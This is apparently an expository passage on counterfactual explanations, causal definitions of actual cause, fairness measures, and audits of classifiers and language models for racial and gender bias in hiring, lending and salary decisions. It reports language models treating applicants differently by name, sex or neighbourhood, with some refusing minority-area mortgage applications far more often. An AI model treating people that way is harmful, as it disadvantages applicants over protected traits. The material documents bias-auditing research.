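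Liao, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Robust Counterfactual Explanations via Conditional Gaussian Network Classifiers*, build the links between features into the classifier. For each class, their model treats each feature as a prediction from the features linked to it plus normally distributed noise. The search for a counterfactual uses a distance measure that is small for changes that follow the usual correlations. It also requires the new decision to hold despite small errors in making the changes.

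Liao and colleagues' method works only for their type of classifier, so it can't explain a lender's existing neural network. It can also be slow. On a diabetes dataset with eight features, one solver took about 2 seconds when the features had no links and 872 seconds when they had 18. A second solver took less than a tenth of a second but can't guarantee the best answer. The experiments measured speed and robustness, not realism, and Liao and colleagues concede that when the two classes are far apart, their counterfactuals may fall where there are few data. They also say the links represent dependence among features and need not be causal.

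### Which question each choice answers

Suppose the applicant asks about an income of 60, and that the average savings of people who earn 60 are 38. The three main choices then give three different scores:

| Question | Savings used | Score | What one needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would the model return if only the income on the form were 60? | 25 | 39 | the model |
| What would it have returned if the applicant had earned 60? | 35 | 45 | the model and how income affects savings |
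| What does the model return, on average, for people who earn 60? | 38 on average | 46.8 | the model and data on other applicants |

Whether income directly affects repayment is a further question, and under strict conditions a comparison with the other features fixed can answer it. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, prove that a feature's average direct effect on the prediction is non-zero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the real outcome, provided that:

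- the model reproduces the true probabilities of the outcome exactly
- there are no unobserved variables
- no feature is a consequence of the outcome
- every statistical independence in the data reflects the causal structure, and the reverse

A model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales alone violates the condition on unobserved variables, because hot weather increases both. Two features that are always equal violate the last condition, and the data also don't define the true probabilities for cases where they differ. Cheng and colleagues extend the result to some unobserved causes, but their extension occasionally produces false positives.

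For questions about the model itself, Hooker and Mentch suggest drawing an ICE curve with a solid line over values that are common among cases with similar other features, and a broken line elsewhere. The applicant can still read off a score of 39 at an income of 60, and can also see whether the lender's model had examples of such people to learn from. Drawing the solid part requires an estimate of which incomes are usual for people with savings of 25, but an error in that estimate would not change the scores the curve shows.

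## Necessary and sufficient inputs, and what a zero effect means

Suppose a model always gives the same output for the same form. If changing only one entry on a form changes the output, that one pair of forms proves that the model uses the entry. If the output stays the same, the model may still use the entry. Changing it to another value might affect the output, as might changing it on a form with different values elsewhere.

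Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, use a small rule that shows this well. It has three inputs, each either 1 or 0, and approves an applicant if

0.4 x1 + 0.1 x2 + 0.1 x3 ≥ 0.5

Take an applicant for whom all three inputs are 1, and suppose that the model returns only the decision:

| Inputs changed to 0 | Sum | Decision |
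|---|---|---|
| none | 0.6 | approve |
| x1 | 0.2 | refuse |
| x2 | 0.5 | approve |
| x3 | 0.5 | approve |
| x2 and x3 | 0.4 | refuse |

Changing the inputs one at a time would show an effect only for x1. But the applicant also needs either x2 or x3, and has both. The decision is overdetermined, meaning the applicant has more than enough to produce it. If the model returned the sum instead of the decision, changing x2 would lower the output by 0.1, which would reveal the dependence. A zero effect on a decision is therefore weaker evidence than a zero effect on a score.

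To prove that the model ignores x2, one would have to compare the decisions for x2 = 1 and x2 = 0 under all four combinations of x1 and x3. The decisions differ in only one of the four, when x1 is 1 and x3 is 0. With 20 yes-or-no features, each feature would require 524,288 comparisons. Checking the model's list of inputs is much quicker, since a feature that the model never receives can't have a direct effect.

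### Causes of an overdetermined decision

Courts often ask whether a harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. The value x1 = 1 passes this but-for test because changing it alone reverses the decision, while the values of x2 and x3 fail. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, illustrates the weakness of the test with a forest fire. Lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned the forest down. Removing only the lightning or only the match would not have prevented the fire, so neither passes the test.

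Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of an actual cause, meaning a cause of one particular event, in *Causes and Explanations* (2001). Their definition lets us change some of the other variables before applying the but-for test, subject to conditions that exclude events with no part in the outcome. If we first set x3 to 0, changing x2 reverses the decision, so x2 = 1 is a cause of the approval.

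This can make it too easy to be a cause. Halpern discusses an election that one candidate wins by 17 votes to 2. All 17 of the winner's voters count as causes of the victory, and the loser's two voters do not. But if a third candidate also runs and gets no votes, those two voters become causes as well. This is because if eight of the winner's voters had chosen the third candidate, the result would have been 9, 2 and 8, and one of the loser's voters could then have created a tie by also switching to the third candidate.

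Halpern's modified definition lets us hold other variables at their actual values but not change them. Under this definition, the cause of the fire is the lightning and the match together, and each is only part of a cause. In the approval rule, x1 = 1 is a cause by itself, and x2 = 1 and x3 = 1 together are another.

Whether something counts as a cause can also depend on how the program computes its decision. Suppose the lender's software first checks whether only x1 and x2 are 1, whether only x1 and x3 are 1, and whether all three are 1. It then approves the applicant if any answer is yes, which gives exactly the same decisions as the original rule. But if we hold the first two answers at their actual value of "no" and set x2 to 0, the program refuses the applicant, so x2 = 1 is now a cause by itself.

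Halpern adds variables to the fire example in the same way and considers the changed verdict an advantage, because anyone who includes such variables presumably cares how the fire came about. This sensitivity to added variables is a drawback when explaining a function f, because two programs that return the same output for every input can still differ in what caused that output.

### Changes that reverse a decision and values that guarantee it

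Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, avoid this problem by using only the model's inputs and outputs. They define two kinds of explanation:

- A contrastive explanation is a set of features that can reverse the decision if they change together, with no feature to spare.
- An abductive explanation is a set of features whose current values guarantee the decision whatever the other features are, again with none to spare.

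For our applicant, the contrastive explanations are {x1} and {x2, x3}, and the abductive ones are {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}. Each abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that this always holds, and that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets with this property, called minimal hitting sets. Likewise, the contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the abductive ones.

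If a set of features shares none with some contrastive explanation, changing the features in that explanation can reverse the decision while leaving the set untouched, so the set's values don't guarantee the decision. If the set shares a feature with every contrastive explanation, changing only the features outside it can never reverse the decision, so its values guarantee the decision. A feature that can reverse the decision when changed alone, like x1, therefore belongs to every abductive explanation.

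The theorem also helps check work done by hand. In Ignatiev and colleagues' own example, a decision tree predicts that a user will read, rather than skip, a short text by a known author that starts a new thread. The paper gives {short, new thread} as the only abductive explanation. But the tree predicts "skip" if the same short text is a follow-up by an unknown author, so {thread, author} is a contrastive explanation. By the theorem, {short, known author} must then be a second abductive explanation.

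Abductive explanations are closely related to Richard Wright's NESS test in law, which something passes if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set. The value x2 = 1 passes, because {x1, x2} is sufficient and {x1} is not. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which a version of this test agrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition.

When there are more than two possible results, people may ask why they got one result rather than another specific one. Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (*Why this and not that?*, 2025) answer such questions by computing causes of both results and comparing them.

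Even a complete list of explanations for one applicant can leave out features that the model uses. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with an income below 20, and refuses people with higher incomes only if they have defaulted on a loan. For an applicant with an income of 15 and no defaults, income is the only contrastive explanation and the only abductive one. Past defaults appear in neither, although they determine the decision for everyone with an income of 20 or more.

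### Degrees of necessity and sufficiency

No single input in the three-input rule guarantees approval, and in real models such inputs are rare. Mothilal and colleagues therefore measure necessity and sufficiency by degree. For counterfactual explanations, the necessity of a value is the share of approved cases with that value in which changing it alone would reverse the decision. Its sufficiency is the share of all cases with that value that the model approves. If the eight combinations of inputs are equally common, the results are:

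| Value | Reverses our applicant's decision alone | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 | yes | 100% | 75% |
| x2 = 1 | no | 50% | 50% |
| x3 = 1 | no | 50% | 50% |

Real models have too many combinations to check, so Mothilal and colleagues searched for counterfactuals with DiCE, which looks for a varied set, and with their own version of Wachter and colleagues' method. To measure necessity, they let the search change only one feature and counted how many of the requested counterfactuals it found. To measure sufficiency, they fixed that feature, let the search change all the others, and recorded how far the success rate fell below that of a search over every feature.

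They tested the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest, using 200 cases from each of three datasets about income and credit. In a German credit dataset with 20 features, none of the top three had a necessity above 50%, and often it was below 30%. Changing the other 17 features together produced almost all the requested counterfactuals. Fixing a top feature made practically no difference in the German data or the income data. In loan data from LendingClub, LIME ranked the company's own loan grade first for 98% of cases and SHAP for 73%, but even the grade's sufficiency was below 20% when DiCE searched for counterfactuals.

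These results partly reflect how the measures work. Seventeen features offer many more ways to reverse a decision than one does. Only distinct counterfactuals count, so a yes-or-no feature can supply at most one. If the researchers request eight, its necessity can't exceed one eighth.

The sufficiency measure also depends on how many counterfactuals we request. For our applicant, x1 has a sufficiency of zero if we request one, because the program can change x2 and x3 instead. If we request five, its sufficiency is 80%, because only one of the five refused combinations has x1 = 1. The experiments do show that changing a feature that LIME or SHAP ranks highly may not reverse the decision.

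Mothilal and colleagues also scored each feature by how often it changed in the counterfactuals. On the German data, the correlation between DiCE's scores and those of LIME and SHAP was below 0.25 and sometimes negative. The features that LIME ranked 13th and 18th were DiCE's top two in 98% of cases. Some disagreement is expected because DiCE is designed to spread its changes over different features.

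But LIME and SHAP also disagreed with each other. Their scores agreed closely on the two datasets with eight features but had almost no correlation on a hospital admissions model with 222 features. Ignatiev and colleagues, by contrast, report a strong correlation between contrastive explanations and SHAP, so agreement on one dataset doesn't reliably predict agreement on another.

### What the explanation assumes about the other features

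Mothilal and colleagues assume that features are independent of one another. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, argues that when features do influence one another, a counterfactual explanation is incomplete unless it lists what happens to the others. There are three possibilities:

- Hold all the other features at their actual values, which gives the direct effect.
- Leave them all alone, so that they respond to the change, which gives the total effect.
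- Hold some of them at their actual values and leave the rest alone.

Leaving a feature alone, so that it can change with the others, is different from holding it fixed. Our original applicant would qualify with an income of 52.9 if their savings rose along with it. An applicant who heard only the income figure might get the raise, spend the extra money and be refused again because their savings hadn't risen. Beckers would therefore add to the explanation the condition that nobody interferes with the savings.

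Claims that something is sufficient have the same problem. In Beckers' version of Karimi and colleagues' loan example, salary plus five times savings must exceed 225,000, and savings equal 30% of salary plus an initial deposit. A salary of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 are sufficient, because they give savings of 40,000. But an applicant who is told this and then spends 20,000 of the savings no longer qualifies.

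Beckers proves that if no feature influences another, the three versions of counterfactual explanation are equivalent. His three notions of sufficiency also become equivalent, as do several notions of cause. This is why these distinctions didn't come up for the three-input rule, and why researchers who assume independent features can't detect them.

Beckers also defines actual cause in a way that covers overdetermined decisions. Suppose an applicant to the same lender has a salary of 250,000 and a deposit of 50,000. The deposit alone is enough for approval, so no change in salary would reverse the decision. But the salary is also enough whatever happens to the savings, and a salary of 200,000 would not be. Beckers therefore counts the salary of 250,000, rather than 200,000, as an actual cause of the approval. This is useful to an applicant considering taking a job that pays 200,000 and spending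 their savings.

In another of Beckers' examples, one recruiter rejects every religious candidate and another rejects everyone else. Nobody gets the job, so changing a candidate's religion never changes the outcome. Comparing inputs and outputs therefore couldn't show that religion was the reason for every rejection.

### Incompatible kinds of explanation

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* shows that no method can have all the properties one might want. It states nine properties as axioms and proves that seven combinations of them are impossible. For example, no method can satisfy all three of these:

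- It always finds an explanation.
- The explanation contains only values that the case does not already have.
- Every case with those values gets a different decision from the original one.

The paper's example is a model that suggests where to take a friend, based on the weather and the friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day, it suggests the cinema for a friend who likes reading. If the friend liked skiing instead, it would suggest the mountains. But it suggests the cinema for skiers in mild weather, so liking skiing does not always rule out the cinema. Hot weather always rules it out, because the model then suggests the beach for everyone.

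The paper finds five kinds of counterfactual explanation. Two identify values the case already has that are necessary for the decision, either for every case with that decision or for this case alone. The other three identify values that would be sufficient to change the decision (Mothilal and colleagues use "sufficient" differently). The first of these gives values that change the decision for every case that has them, as hot weather does. The second gives values that change it only for this case, as skiing does. The third is like the first, except that all its values must be new to this case.

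Nearly all existing methods, including searches for the nearest change, give explanations like "likes skiing", which guarantee a different decision only for the one altered case. The paper suggests that necessary reasons suit people better, because they are shorter and there are fewer of them, but they don't always exist. The friend who likes reading has none on a freezing day, because whichever features are chosen, there is a way to change them all that still leads to the cinema. The paper bases its suggestion on earlier findings that people prefer short explanations, and did not test the five kinds on anyone.

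### Guarantees beyond one altered case

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) extends the guarantee to a whole set of altered cases. Each explanation specifies which features change and to what values, which must keep their present values, and which can take any value.

For example, the three-input rule refuses an applicant with x1 = 1 and the other two inputs at 0. Changing x2 to 1 leads to approval as long as x1 stays at 1, whatever x3 is. To find such an explanation, the method proceeds as follows:

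1. Find a contrastive explanation and an altered case that gets the new decision, here the one with x2 = 1.
2. Find an abductive explanation for the altered case that includes every changed feature, here {x1, x2}. The paper proves that one always exists.
3. Require the unchanged features in that set to keep their values, here x1, and leave all the others free.

They tested the method on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets, using tree-based models and small neural networks. It always finished, taking an average of 2.1 seconds for the tree models and 0.3 seconds for the networks, and typically changed only one or two features. Listing all the altered cases that reverse the decision with the fewest changes was much harder. For the tree models, 428 of the 3,755 attempts reached the five-minute limit, and one prediction had 17,697 such altered cases.

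The guarantee covers more for some models than for others. On average, 58.3% of features were free in the tree models, but only 17.4% were in the neural networks. For the neural networks, 21.8% of the explanations had no free features, so each covered only a single altered case, like any other counterfactual. Choosing the altered case more carefully raised the share of free features to 22.2%.

The guarantee also applies only to the exact new values. For our original applicant, an income of 62.5 is enough if savings stay at 25, but lower savings would lead to a refusal. Savings must therefore be fixed too, so no input is free to vary, and the guarantee doesn't cover an income of 63. It is more useful here to know that higher income always helps the applicant under the lender's formula.

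### From one case to the whole model

An effect on one applicant doesn't generally tell us the effect on another. In Goldstein and colleagues' simulation, the same change raised the output for half the cases and lowered it for the other half. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar problem in research on the internal workings of language models. Researchers might find a change to a model's internal activity that would have made it refuse a particular harmful request. Extending that finding to other requests requires a structural model of how the language model's parts produce its output.

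Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers in this field and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They recommend that researchers specify the quantity they are estimating, the changes they are considering and the explanations that fit their evidence equally well.

The same advice applies to input features. Suppose we know only that the three-input model approves our applicant and still does when x2 is 0. This settles two of the eight possible input combinations, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit what we know. They include the real rule, a rule that approves everybody and a rule that depends only on x1. For another applicant, with x1 = 1, x2 = 1 and x3 = 0, changing x2 to 0 reverses the decision under the real rule but has no effect under the other two.

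If we know that a 1 never counts against anyone, only 14 of the 64 rules remain. But all three rules just mentioned are among them, so we still can't tell what x2 does for the other applicant.

A stronger assumption is that the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. Raising income from 40 to 60 then adds the same number of points for everyone, as it does in our original lender's formula. The effect on the decision can still differ from person to person. In the three-input rule, changing x2 from 1 to 0 always lowers the sum by 0.1, but it reverses the decision only for someone whose sum was at least 0.5 and less than 0.6 beforehand.

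An auditor who knows nothing about the model's structure can test a random sample of cases. Suppose they make the same change to one feature on 300 randomly chosen applications and the decision never changes. If the change affected the decision for 1% or more of applicants, the chance of this result would be less than 5%, so it probably affects fewer than that. The conclusion covers only that change and the population the applications came from. If the lender starts accepting applications from students, for example, the auditor will need a new sample.

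## Testing for discrimination by changing a protected attribute

Auditors can use direct effects to test whether a model treats people differently because of a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law restricts decisions. The test works as follows:

1. Take a real case, such as a loan application, run the model and record the score and decision.
2. Change only the recorded race or sex and run the model again.
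3. Compare the two outputs.
4. Repeat this for many cases and count the changes in each direction.

In *Detection and Evaluation of bias-inducing Features in Machine learning*, Openja, Laberge and Khomh (2023) apply the same idea to every feature in a dataset, which can reveal sensitive features that nobody had suspected. They swap a feature's values and measure how far the distribution of predictions moves. But comparing distributions can miss changes that cancel out. If a swap raises the output for 100 applicants from 31 to 39 and lowers it for another 100 from 39 to 31, the distribution stays the same. Comparing the outputs case by case reveals these changes.

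The test resembles a correspondence experiment, in which researchers send employers fictitious job applications that differ in a sign of the applicant's identity, usually the name. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published one conducted in Boston and Chicago. Applications with White-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*). In a later and much larger experiment of over 83,000 applications, employers were 2.1 percentage points less likely to contact applicants with distinctively Black names (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026, *Before a Human Reads the Name*).

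Experiments with employers estimate only average effects, because an employer can't judge the same application twice as if for the first time. With a model, an auditor can run every application twice, changing only the protected attribute, and compare the two outputs for each applicant.

### What a changed or unchanged output shows

As with any other input, if changing a protected attribute changes a deterministic model's output, the model uses that attribute, but an unchanged output doesn't prove that the model ignores it. An unchanged output is also weak evidence of fairness, because the model may rely on a proxy, a feature that carries information about the protected attribute. Changing the recorded race, for example, leaves every proxy at its observed value. This is why Datta and colleagues' measure of gender's influence fell to zero when they removed gender from a model, although the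 model's predictions remained almost as strongly correlated with gender as before.

### A model that reads postcode but not race

Suppose the lender takes 5 points off the score of anyone who lives in the south of the city:

f = 0.4 I + 0.6 S − 5 × south

The variable "south" is 1 for people who live in the south and 0 for everyone else. An applicant from racial group B lives in the south and has an income of 50 and savings of 35. Their score is 20 + 21 − 5 = 36, so the lender refuses the loan. The model doesn't use race as an input, so changing the recorded group from B to A leaves the score at 36. The direct effect of race is zero for this applicant and for all others.

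Now suppose that, because of past discrimination in housing, 80% of group B live in the south but only 20% of group A do, and that race doesn't affect income or savings. Suppose also that the applicant would have lived in the north if they had been a member of group A. Their score would then have been 41, and the lender would have approved the loan. The total effect of race is +5, all of it through the postcode.

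To work out how likely this is, we need an equation for where people live. Each person has a background term U, which covers everything besides their group that affects where they live and is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. Members of group B live in the south if U is below 0.8, and members of group A if U is below 0.2. The applicant lives in the south, so their U is below 0.8. They would have lived in the north as a member of group A if their U is at least 0.2, which has a probability of 0.6 / 0.8 = 75%. The average total effect for such applicants is therefore 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 points.

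Other equations fit the same housing records. If the factors that keep a person in the south as a member of one group were independent of those that would keep them there as a member of the other, the probability would be 80%.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a definition of fairness based on the total effect. A model is counterfactually fair to a person if its prediction would have had the same probability distribution had that person belonged to another group. In symbols, for a person with features x and protected attribute a, and for every possible score y and every other value a′ of the attribute:

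P(score would be y under a | x, a) = P(score would be y under a′ | x, a)

When the attribute changes, the features it influences change too, but the person's background factors stay the same. The lender's model fails this test because the applicant is certain to score 36 as a member of group B, but as a member of group A would have a 25% chance of scoring 36 and a 75% chance of scoring 41.

Kusner and colleagues proved that a model is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the attribute does not influence. In this example, the lender could meet this condition by dropping the postcode.

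Leaving out the protected attribute itself can make a model less fair, as their example of a car insurer shows. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but don't drive more aggressively. The insurer can observe the preference for red but not the aggression. In a simple linear version:

preference for red = aggression + group

accident rate = aggression

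where "group" is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. A model that reads only the preference for red, and gives it a weight of w, has a direct effect of group of zero but a total effect of w. It charges members of the group more for no good reason. A model that reads both inputs can learn the correct formula, which is preference for red minus group. Its direct effect of group is −1, but joining the group would also raise the preference for red by 1, so the total effect is zero.

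A test that changes only the recorded race would therefore pass the unfair model and flag the fair one. A non-zero direct effect proves that a model uses race, but whether that use harms anyone depends on the rest of the model.

Counterfactual fairness is also a demanding standard. Kusner and colleagues consider a case where prejudiced employers reject qualified members of a group, who then default on loans more often because they are out of work. A model that predicted every default correctly would still not be counterfactually fair, since some of those people would have had jobs and repaid if they had belonged to another group. Whether a lender should have to make up for employers' prejudice is a moral and political question that can't be settled with a causal model.

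### Three sources of a gap between groups

Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, start from the observed gap between two groups' decisions and divide it by cause. If 0 is the advantaged group and 1 the disadvantaged one, they define three effects on the probability of a decision:

- The counterfactual direct effect is the change, among people who actually belong to a given group, if the attribute goes from 0 to 1 and the mediators keep the values they would have had under 0.
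- The counterfactual indirect effect is the change among such people if the attribute stays at 0 and the mediators take the values they would have had under 1.
- The counterfactual spurious effect is the difference that would remain between the two groups if everyone's attribute were 0. It comes from common causes of the attribute and the decision.

In a linear model, the three effects add up to the observed gap. In general, the gap equals the sum of the other two effects minus the direct effect of the opposite change, as in Pearl's formula for the total effect. The same definitions work for average scores. In the postcode example, the average deduction is 4 points for group B and 1 point for group A. If the groups have the same incomes and savings, the gap is 3 points, all of it indirect.

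Zhang and Bareinboim illustrate the spurious effect with a company that hires only people with more education. In their example, education makes people less religious, and religious people live closer to places of worship. In their simulated data, the company hires every non-believer and no believers. The direct and indirect effects are still both zero, because the company considers neither religion nor address. The whole gap is spurious because education influences both religion and hiring.

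A gap of zero can be just as misleading. In another of their simulations, the two groups had almost the same outcomes because large direct and indirect effects cancelled each other out.

The direct effect resembles what US lawyers call disparate treatment, treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute. The indirect and spurious effects are closer to disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral rule leads to worse outcomes for one group. Zhang and Bareinboim's example is redlining, where banks deny services to residents of certain areas, using location as a proxy for race. Counterfactual fairness is also closer to disparate impact because it includes effects that pass through other features, though it excludes spurious effects.

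These matches are only approximate. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) points out that US employment law also prohibits decisions in which race or sex was "a motivating factor", even if other factors contributed. An employer who had two reasons to reject a candidate, each sufficient on its own and one of them her sex, could break this rule even though changing her sex would not change the decision.

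### Whether race or sex can change alone

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also make a more basic objection, using a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants because women more often applied to competitive departments. Within departments, the gap disappeared. Pearl analyses the case with a diagram in which sex influences admission both directly and through the choice of department. He measures the direct effect by comparing men and women who apply to the same department.

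Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say this diagram treats sex as a bodily trait that would stay the same even if it had no connection with the subjects people choose. They argue that such connections are part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society. They compare sex to being Catholic. Believing in the Pope's authority and going to Mass are part of what makes someone Catholic, not effects of a separate property of being Catholic, so it is unclear what "the effect of being Catholic with these beliefs and practices held fixed" would mean.

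Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* by asking what race would have to be for the test to make sense. If races do not exist, there is nothing to change. If society creates races through history and unequal power, a person's race can't be changed while their social position stays the same. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that the test only fits a view of race as a biological trait, and that this view is scientifically outdated.

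One reply is that the audit changes a record or a perception, not a person. Kusner and colleagues suggested that researchers could intervene on how others perceive someone's race. Kasirzadeh and Smart reject this suggestion because people don't agree on what they perceive when they perceive race. Weinberger, in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, similarly observes that many experiments on discrimination manipulate a signal through which race influences an outcome. Weinberger acknowledges that it is also difficult to decide what counts as a signal of race, because this requires social and moral judgements as well as causal ones.

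The reply succeeds for a model with a column for race, because the function f takes a code as input and the effect of changing that code doesn't depend on what race is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that this kind of test is possible. They say it would be easy to tell a decision-maker that a candidate is Catholic but doesn't attend Mass, and then observe the decision. But they deny that the result isolates the effect of Catholicism.

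The objection is stronger against total effects and counterfactual fairness, which require describing the life a person would have led as a member of another group. It also affects what counts as discrimination. If living in the south is part of what it means to belong to group B, then a penalty for living there is a penalty for belonging to group B, even though the direct effect of race is zero.

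*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) tries to take this criticism into account. To test a woman's complaint against a lender, for example, the method would use a causal model to estimate what her income and savings would have been if she were a man, then look for men with those values instead of her current ones. This avoids holding the other features fixed, but it still relies on the kind of causal diagram that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject.

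### Name swaps in language models

The text given to a language model often doesn't state a person's race, so auditors usually change the name on an application, though they sometimes state the race outright. The results conflict. Studies from 2024 cited in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found that models gave less favourable advice for names associated with women and racial minorities, preferred White applicants to Hispanic ones in hiring emails, and favoured White female-sounding names in hiring and salary recommendations.

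Some of the disagreement comes from differences between models. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models the same 24,024 pairs of applications for real US job postings. The applications in each pair differed only in the name, and the models had to decide whether to offer each applicant a phone interview. GPT-3.5, released in 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 models released in 2024 or later, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5 was also the only model that significantly favoured men. Most of the later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

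Keita and colleagues nevertheless found an advantage for men when they asked models for salary estimates. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and gave them to five models, each acting as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Differences between racial groups were less consistent.

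Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. They wanted to check an earlier finding about charitable aid, that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after correcting for the number of tests. In ratings from 1 to 5, Black-sounding names had an advantage of only 0.047 points.

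A finding of no difference is informative only if the test could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in some of the data and recovered the larger ones reliably. For rankings of job applicants, they could also rule out a penalty as large as the biggest one in the earlier research, but they couldn't for rankings in lending or triage.

They also found that the form of an audit can determine its result. When four candidates had identical applications under different names, the models always ranked them equally and, when asked about the request, usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. But the models also ranked candidates equally when they differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so these ties don't show how the models treat race. When candidates had different qualifications, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, an effect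 at least comparable to any difference between demographic groups.

### The same model under different tests

The results of mortgage lending audits depend heavily on what the auditor changes. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), the prompts stated each applicant's race outright, and models recommended different interest rates for Black and White applicants who were otherwise identical. The gaps were generally smaller when the prompt gave more financial information.

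Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, changed only the name in 1,500 pairs of made-up mortgage applications and found no racial gap in the models' decisions. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, left out names and race and changed the neighbourhood. They took 8,373 real applications from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents and paired each with a copy set in a mostly White area of the same city region with a similar relative income. The applicant's finances stayed the same, but the prompt included the area's percentage of minority residents.

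Three of the four small open models tested refused the minority-area version significantly more often. The largest gap was in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the Hispanic-area versions and 34.0% of the White-area ones. Telling the models to ignore neighbourhood demographics did not consistently reduce the gaps. The fourth model, Mistral-7B, made nearly the same decisions for both versions, but when it refused both, it usually gave more reasons for refusing the minority-area one.

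Llama-3.1-8B appears in three of these audits, with three different results:

| Audit | Decision | What changed | Result for Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | job interview | name | favoured Black-sounding names by 3.01 points |
| Tripathy and Buckmann | mortgage | name | no racial gap |
| Agarwal and colleagues | mortgage | neighbourhood | refused minority-area versions up to 20.6 points more often |

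These results are consistent with one another because each audit tested a different combination of input and decision. A name swap holds the neighbourhood fixed, so it can't detect a penalty for living in a minority area. An auditor who tested only names would have missed by far the largest gap in the table.

### What else a name signals

A name can also suggest a person's education, income or citizenship, and a model that gives a lower score to a certain name may be responding to any of these. Experiments that use names to signal race assume that people respond only to the race a name suggests. Butler and Homola tested this assumption in *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, using public records and a large number of names, and they defend the use of such names. However, their evidence comes from people's responses, and language models may respond differently.

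A name may also fail to signal race. Keita and colleagues added other cues to their résumés, such as affiliations and languages, and asked four models to identify each candidate's group. The models correctly identified almost all the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 48% of the Native American ones and 8% of the White ones. When they failed, they mostly answered that they could not tell. A comparison between Black and White versions may therefore compare a candidate whose race is clear to the model with one whose race is not.

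Extra cues also make it harder to say what caused a difference. In their main experiment, Keita and colleagues used words such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female versions. In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, they varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. The masculine wording raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while the male name, title and pronouns clearly raised it in only four. In those four, the name, title and pronouns accounted for between a third and three fifths of the original gap.

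### From single cases to systematic bias

One changed decision doesn't show which group a model favours. In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-3.5 gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs, choosing only the White-named applicant in 953 and only the Black-named applicant in 443. Someone who saw only one of those 443 pairs might conclude that the model favours Black applicants.

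The gap is the difference between these counts as a share of the total, (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12%. To check whether it could be due to chance, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which considers only the pairs with different answers. If the model had no overall preference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to favour either applicant. We would then expect about 698 pairs in each direction, and a count above 735 or below 661 would occur less than one time in 20. The observed count of 953 is far outside that range. The result also held when the researchers accounted for each job posting appearing in several pairs.

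The more groups and tasks an audit covers, the more differences will appear by chance. If there were no real differences, an auditor who made 36 independent comparisons and accepted a 5% risk of error in each would expect about two false findings. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore corrected for the number of tests. Auditors also need to test both groups on the same applications. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's checks, Black-sounding names seemed to score 0.32 points lower, but the difference shrank to 0.01 after they accounted for the two groups having appeared on different applications.

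The average gap can also be small even when many individual answers change. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total, although its overall gap was 3 points. Even Gemma-4-31B, which had the fewest changes among the later models, gave different answers in 547 pairs. Many of these changes may depend on the particular names and have little to do with race, and they largely cancel out in the average. But in each case, an applicant with the same qualifications would have received a different answer under another name.

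## Changing one thing in a text given to a language model

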